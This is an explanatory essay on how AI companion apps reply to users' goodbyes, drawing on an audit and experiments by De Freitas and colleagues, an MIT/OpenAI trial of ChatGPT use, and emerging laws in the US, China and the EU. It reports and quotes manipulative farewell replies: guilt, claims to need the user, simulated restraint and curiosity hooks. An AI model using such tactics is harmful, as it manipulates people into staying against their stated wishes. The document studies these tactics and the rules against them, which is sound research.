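Benchmarks can measure whether a chatbot invites false friendship, but not whether this keeps users talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested this when users said goodbye, the point at which their wishes are clearest. Five of the six companion apps often responded with guilt, pressure or hints meant to tempt the user to stay, and in experiments such replies kept people talking longer. American states, China and the EU have begun to restrict how companion chatbots retain users, but several of the new rules may not cover the tactic that worked best.

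### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues estimated how often people say goodbye to a chatbot before leaving by searching three collections of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". They found at least one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those in each of the other two collections. Among the longest conversations, the share sometimes passed 50%. A rule about goodbyes would therefore apply to only a minority of conversations, including many of the long ones.

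The researchers then audited PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand.

They judged 59% of the replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.ai and 14% on Chai. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no such replies. The study's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31%.

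The audit doesn't show that the companies planned these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written to be jealous may try to stop users from leaving whether or not the company wants longer sessions. Chai's researchers openly trained a chatbot to lengthen conversations, yet Chai had the lowest share of these replies among the five. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, from developers' instructions or from some side effect of the two.

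### How long the replies kept people talking

In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to send a goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned Jessie's answer, which was either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

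Each of the five replies used a different tactic. Jessie hinted that the user would miss something ("I want to say one more thing"), acted out grabbing the user's arm, demanded an answer, complained that the user was leaving too soon, or claimed to need the user. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment on how such replies harm the company.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
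|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at something to come | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "Leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claim to need the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is large because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral farewell. The hint kept people for only an extra 82 seconds. Someone who saw it once a day would lose about eight hours a year if it kept working equally well, far less than the 48 minutes a day of unwanted use in the digital addiction experiment. The hint was also one of the rarer tactics, appearing in about 6% of all replies from the five apps that used manipulation.

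The number of messages overstates how many people chose to stay. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written again, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% answered politely, and one participant kept reassuring Jessie while trying to leave.

The researchers asked people afterwards how curious, angry, guilty or entertained they had felt, then tested which feelings statistically accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity accounted for it after the hint. Anger accounted for some of the additional messages and words after all five replies, but not for additional time, probably because angry people wrote a short retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect.

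This kind of analysis can mislead, because people who stayed may have decided later that they must have been curious. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives firmer support. After a 15-minute chat, those who received the hint rated their curiosity at 68 out of 100, compared with 52 for those who received a neutral farewell. Expected enjoyment was almost the same in both groups (57 and 58). The hint worked equally well after a five-minute chat, so it did not depend on a bond built up over time.

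This result comes close to showing unwanted use, since people stayed after saying goodbye without expecting to enjoy it more. But nobody asked them whether they regretted the extra minute, and they hadn't chosen when to leave, because a message on the screen had told them their time was up. The effect on real users could be larger, since people doing a paid task have a reason to finish quickly that a lonely user late at night doesn't. It could also fade if regular users learn that the "one more thing" is never worth hearing.

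### What the tactics cost the company

If users resented these replies enough to leave, companies would have a reason to drop them even without a law. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a user's goodbye to a fictional companion app and one of the six replies. People who read a reply in which the app claimed to need the user, or tried to restrain them, were much more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. They were also more likely to think the company deserved to be sued.

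The hint had no significant effect on any of these measures, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Commercial pressure could therefore lead companies to drop the clingy messages that make users uncomfortable and keep the hint, which holds users longest.

The participants only read an exchange, however, and the neutral reply was rather cold ("Okay. That's all for now"). A warmer one might have made the milder tactics look worse. With repetition, people may also tire of a hint they tolerated at first, just as Facebook's users took months to react to irrelevant notifications.

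### The four-week trial of ChatGPT

Harm from a companion chatbot would more plausibly build up over weeks than in one conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to nine groups, one for each combination of three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and three kinds of topic (anything, a set personal topic or a set impersonal one).

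On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused these changes.

The trial is better suited to comparing groups. The table shows how the voice groups differed from the text group. The last three rows are estimates adjusted for how long people used the chatbot.

| | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
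|---|---|---|
| Time per day | +1.2 minutes | +1.8 minutes |
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 |

People who talked to the chatbot by voice spent more time with it than people who typed, but ended up slightly less dependent on it. This counts against the assumption that a warmer, more human chatbot must be more addictive.

Adjusting for time weakens the comparison, though, because it matches different kinds of people, which random assignment is meant to prevent. Someone who talked for six minutes a day was typical of the engaging-voice group, but someone who typed for that long was keener than most of the text group. The extra time is also not entirely a sign of engagement, because speaking and listening can take longer than typing and reading.

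People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent on the chatbot than people who could talk about anything.

The trial's most worrying result was that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use, even after adjustment for their earlier scores. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so loneliness may have caused the use, for example if people turned to the chatbot more often during a bad month. Even the most active participant averaged only 28 minutes a day, and the average across all participants was 5.3.

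The trial has other limits as evidence about companions. Most participants (71.5%) had never used one, and the researchers first measured dependence after a week of chatting, so they missed any change during that week. The average score at that point was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages would barely change if a few people were becoming seriously attached.

Newer studies fill some of these gaps. The experiment in which participants temporarily gave up AI had the control group that the ChatGPT trial lacked, and the break made people less lonely and more sociable. The study of Character.AI users followed people who had chosen their own companion, but it had no random assignment.

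This research measures dependence and time spent more than concentration. The dependence scale in the ChatGPT trial covers distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The scale for problematic use covers excessive and compulsive use, which is closer to unwanted use. Neither Fang and colleagues nor De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people found it harder to concentrate afterwards.

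### Reminders every few hours

The laws differ mainly in whether they interrupt a conversation, forbid certain replies or try to prevent a certain kind of relationship.

| Law or proposal | Whom it protects | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | All users | Notice at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human |
| California's SB 243 | Users the company knows to be minors | Reminder at least every three hours to take a break |
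| China's draft rules of December 2025 | All users | Reminder after two hours, and no obstruction when a user wants to leave |
| Washington's 2026 law | Minors | Ban on manipulative engagement techniques |
| Article 14 of the EU's KIDS Act | Anyone not shown to be an adult | Ban on simulated relationships likely to create emotional dependency, and limits on memory |

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. The final text of California's law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It requires reminders for known minors to include a statement that the chatbot is not human.

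Few conversations are likely to last long enough to trigger such a reminder. At their average daily use, the most active person in the ChatGPT trial would have taken more than six days to reach three hours in total. Companion users talk for longer, but the reminder would still not reach people who make many short visits. The hint worked after five minutes of conversation, so a companion could have used it dozens of times before a reminder appeared. SB 243 also doesn't stop a companion from replying "Leaving already?" to a child who follows the reminder's advice.

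The word "knows" weakens the rule further, because a company that never checks ages may know of very few minors. Galissaire explains that the KIDS Act's duties would instead apply unless the provider had established that the user was over 18.

It is also unclear how much a reminder helps when it appears. The closest evidence comes from tests of break prompts and usage notices on phones, where the benefits seemed short-lived.

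Another remedy is to remind people that a chatbot isn't human, but this could backfire. Most users already know it, and someone who turned to a companion because they had nobody else to talk to may feel more alone. In the ChatGPT trial, heavy use of the neutral, more professional voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than heavy use of text. The trial did not test reminders, and this result is again a correlation with time spent, but it gives reason to doubt that a less human chatbot is necessarily safer.

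SB 243 will produce little evidence of its own. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and how they handle users' suicidal thoughts. The reports may contain only the information listed in the law, which does not include users' time spent or the reminders shown to them.

Users who suffer an injury because a company broke the law can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. They don't have to prove the size of their losses to claim the fixed sum, but they must still show that the missing reminder injured them, which will be difficult if nobody can say what effect a reminder would have had.

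### Bans on manipulative replies

An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, according to an analysis by the state Senate Judiciary Committee. That version would also have extended the reminders to all users, but the final law includes neither provision.

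Washington and Oregon have since banned manipulative engagement techniques aimed at minors. Washington's list of banned techniques includes simulating loneliness, guilt or distress when a young user tries to end the conversation, which closely matches a chatbot's claim to need the user. A hint such as "I want to say one more thing" is harder to classify because it simulates no distress. For the ban to apply, a court would have to find that the hint fell under a broader part of it.

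China's draft rules avoided this problem by focusing on what the user wants. A provider of emotional companionship had to offer an easy way to exit, could not obstruct a user who wanted to leave, and had to stop promptly when the user asked to exit through a button or a keyword. Such a rule would apply whether the chatbot tried to delay someone with guilt or with curiosity. A strict reading might rule out a friendly reply to "goodbye", so the provider would need to know how much courtesy counts as obstruction.

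Compliance with rules about farewells is unusually easy to check, because anyone can repeat the audit by De Freitas and colleagues without seeing a company's code. If an app manipulated users in 1% of its farewells, a test of 200 farewells would have an 87% chance of finding at least one case. The test would be weaker evidence of how apps treat long-standing users, because the audit used new accounts or fresh conversations, and a companion may behave differently after months of use.

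A ban on specific replies can also be too narrow. A company that removed every clingy farewell could still have the companion ask an intriguing question just before the user was likely to leave. The company would often have good reason to do this even without a ban, because most conversations contain no goodbye.

California's legislature passed another bill on the subject, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 31 August 2026. The bill amends the section that contains the reminder rule and adds a new chapter on children's safety, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026). The California State Senate announced in *A Victory for Children* that the bill was going to Governor Gavin Newsom. A year earlier, he had vetoed a related bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots were "foreseeably capable" of harms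 such as encouraging self-harm. Almost any chatbot can be talked into something harmful, and Newsom objected that the bill could amount to a complete ban for minors.

### Predicting emotional dependency

Article 14 of the KIDS Act concerns the relationship between chatbot and child rather than individual replies. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risk before launch and, unless they were very small, keep monitoring it afterwards. A chatbot inside a social network, video platform or game could not switch on automatically or appear prominently.

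The same duties would apply to companions and to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. That seems right, because companies' labels are a poor guide to how children use a product. For example, Galissaire (2026) reports in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* that in a YouGov survey of French children, 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who use generative AI confide in it. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) also concludes that separating companions from other chatbots is not meaningful for policy.

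European Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The legal article is narrower than her statement. Roeingh reads it as allowing a companion chatbot to comfort a lonely teenager, and as applying only when the design is likely to turn attachment into dependency.

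The provider has to find that boundary in advance. Roeingh imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely the day before, says it missed them and promises always to be there. Each message is harmless alone, but over months the child may learn to go to the chatbot before anyone else. A design that captivates a 10-year-old might have little effect on a 17-year-old. Agreeable, sympathetic replies can also result from model training, which Article 14 does not expressly mention.

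A provider could try to predict dependency with a trial like the one by Fang and colleagues. If a new version raised the average dependence score by 0.1 points, the provider would need about 840 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change, assuming the same standard deviation as in that trial (0.73). It would need fewer if it adjusted for earlier scores. A large company could easily run a trial that size, but a start-up probably could not.

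Even a trial of that size could miss an increase in severe dependence. If a new design doubled the share of severely dependent children from 1% to 2%, two groups of 500 would contain about 5 and 10 of them, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The trial would also raise an ethical problem, because it would give hundreds of children a version that the company suspects will make them dependent.

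Guessing a chatbot's effects from its design would be cheaper than running a trial, but unreliable. The trial suggests that ChatGPT's engaging voice creates less dependence than text, when most people would probably have predicted more. Monitoring after launch could catch such mistakes if providers looked for children who repeatedly try to leave and don't, or who seem distressed when they can't reach the chatbot, but some of the harm would already have happened. A bill in the US House of Representatives would make developers regularly assess the risk of emotional dependence, as Whitford (2026) reports.

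A list of forbidden replies, like Washington's, spares the provider this guesswork, while a standard based on effects can cover tactics that nobody has thought of yet. But Article 14's standard can miss replies that hint at something to come. These work through curiosity rather than a bond, so they may delay a child every evening without creating any emotional dependency. The KIDS Act's ban on encouraging compulsive or excessive use, in Article 9, might have covered them, but it applies to social media and video-sharing platforms, not chatbots. The act's one-hour limit for younger children doesn't cover chatbots either.

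Galissaire notes that the authorities responsible for the AI Act would enforce the rules on chatbots, while those responsible for the Digital Services Act would supervise social media. Both could supervise a chatbot inside a social network.

Some critics would leave more of these decisions to parents. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that parental controls suit differences between families better than uniform restrictions do. It praises the role for parents in the CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, but considers the bill flawed. Parental controls depend on parents knowing what their children use. In the French survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, but parents' answers put the figure at 26%.

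Adults have much less protection, although all the participants in the farewell experiments and the ChatGPT trial were adults. The Virginia report found documented emotional harm among both adults and minors. The EU's AI Act forbids some manipulation of users of any age, but only where significant harm is likely, and a delay of a minute and a half is very unlikely to cause that. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, considers existing EU law insufficient for companions and looks to the Digital Fairness Act to fill the gap. That act's off switch for "certain AI interactions" could at least let adults disable the hints.

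### Whether a chatbot should remember a child

Article 14 would also stop chatbots, by default, from using what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Roeingh reports that the Commission is concerned that lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Memory also makes a companion feel like someone who knows the child. If it can ask how an argument with a best friend ended, the child may feel that leaving means abandoning someone who cares.

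The research on farewells offers only limited support for this rule. The apps in the audit produced their manipulative replies after four exchanges, with no earlier conversations to draw on, and the hint worked as well on people who had chatted only briefly as on those who had chatted for longer. Erasing a companion chatbot's memory would therefore not stop it from delaying goodbyes. Memory may matter more for dependency, which takes longer to develop, but neither the farewell experiments nor the ChatGPT trial compared chatbots with and without memory.

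Forgetting can also be dangerous. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday night that she wants to die, and on Tuesday asks how many painkillers are in a packet, the chatbot can detect the danger only if it has access to Monday's conversation. The safety exception exists for cases like this. But to use it, the provider has to store what children say and search it for signs of risk, so a rule meant to limit the collection of sensitive information would still require companies to keep some of the most sensitive kinds.

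The Youth AI Privacy Act, a US Senate bill, would let chatbots use only recently collected data to personalise replies to minors, according to a summary from Senator Markey's office. If "recently" included the previous evening, a chatbot could take Monday's conversation into account, but it could also bring up the child's loneliness to keep them talking. After the period ended, it could no longer use either. Article 14's exception depends on the purpose of the data's use rather than its age, so it could allow a chatbot to use a warning for months but not to use the loneliness even the next day, provided the system could tell them apart.

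A provider could separate the two uses. The system might keep a short safety note so that the chatbot is more careful and quicker to suggest help, but never mentions the earlier conversation. This would protect the child without giving them the sense of a friend who remembers. The note could still be wrong, for instance if the child had only been quoting a song, and could then make the chatbot strangely cautious in every later conversation.

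Both proposals would also make chatbots less useful for children's schoolwork. A maths chatbot helps more if it remembers that a pupil struggles with fractions, but Article 14 would apply to it as well as to companions. Letting minors switch memory on would restore that benefit, but a companion chatbot could then ask for permission to remember them, and a lonely child would probably agree. A narrower exception for schoolwork would avoid this, as long as the chatbot stored only what it needed to teach the subject and not personal remarks, such as what the child said about a teacher.
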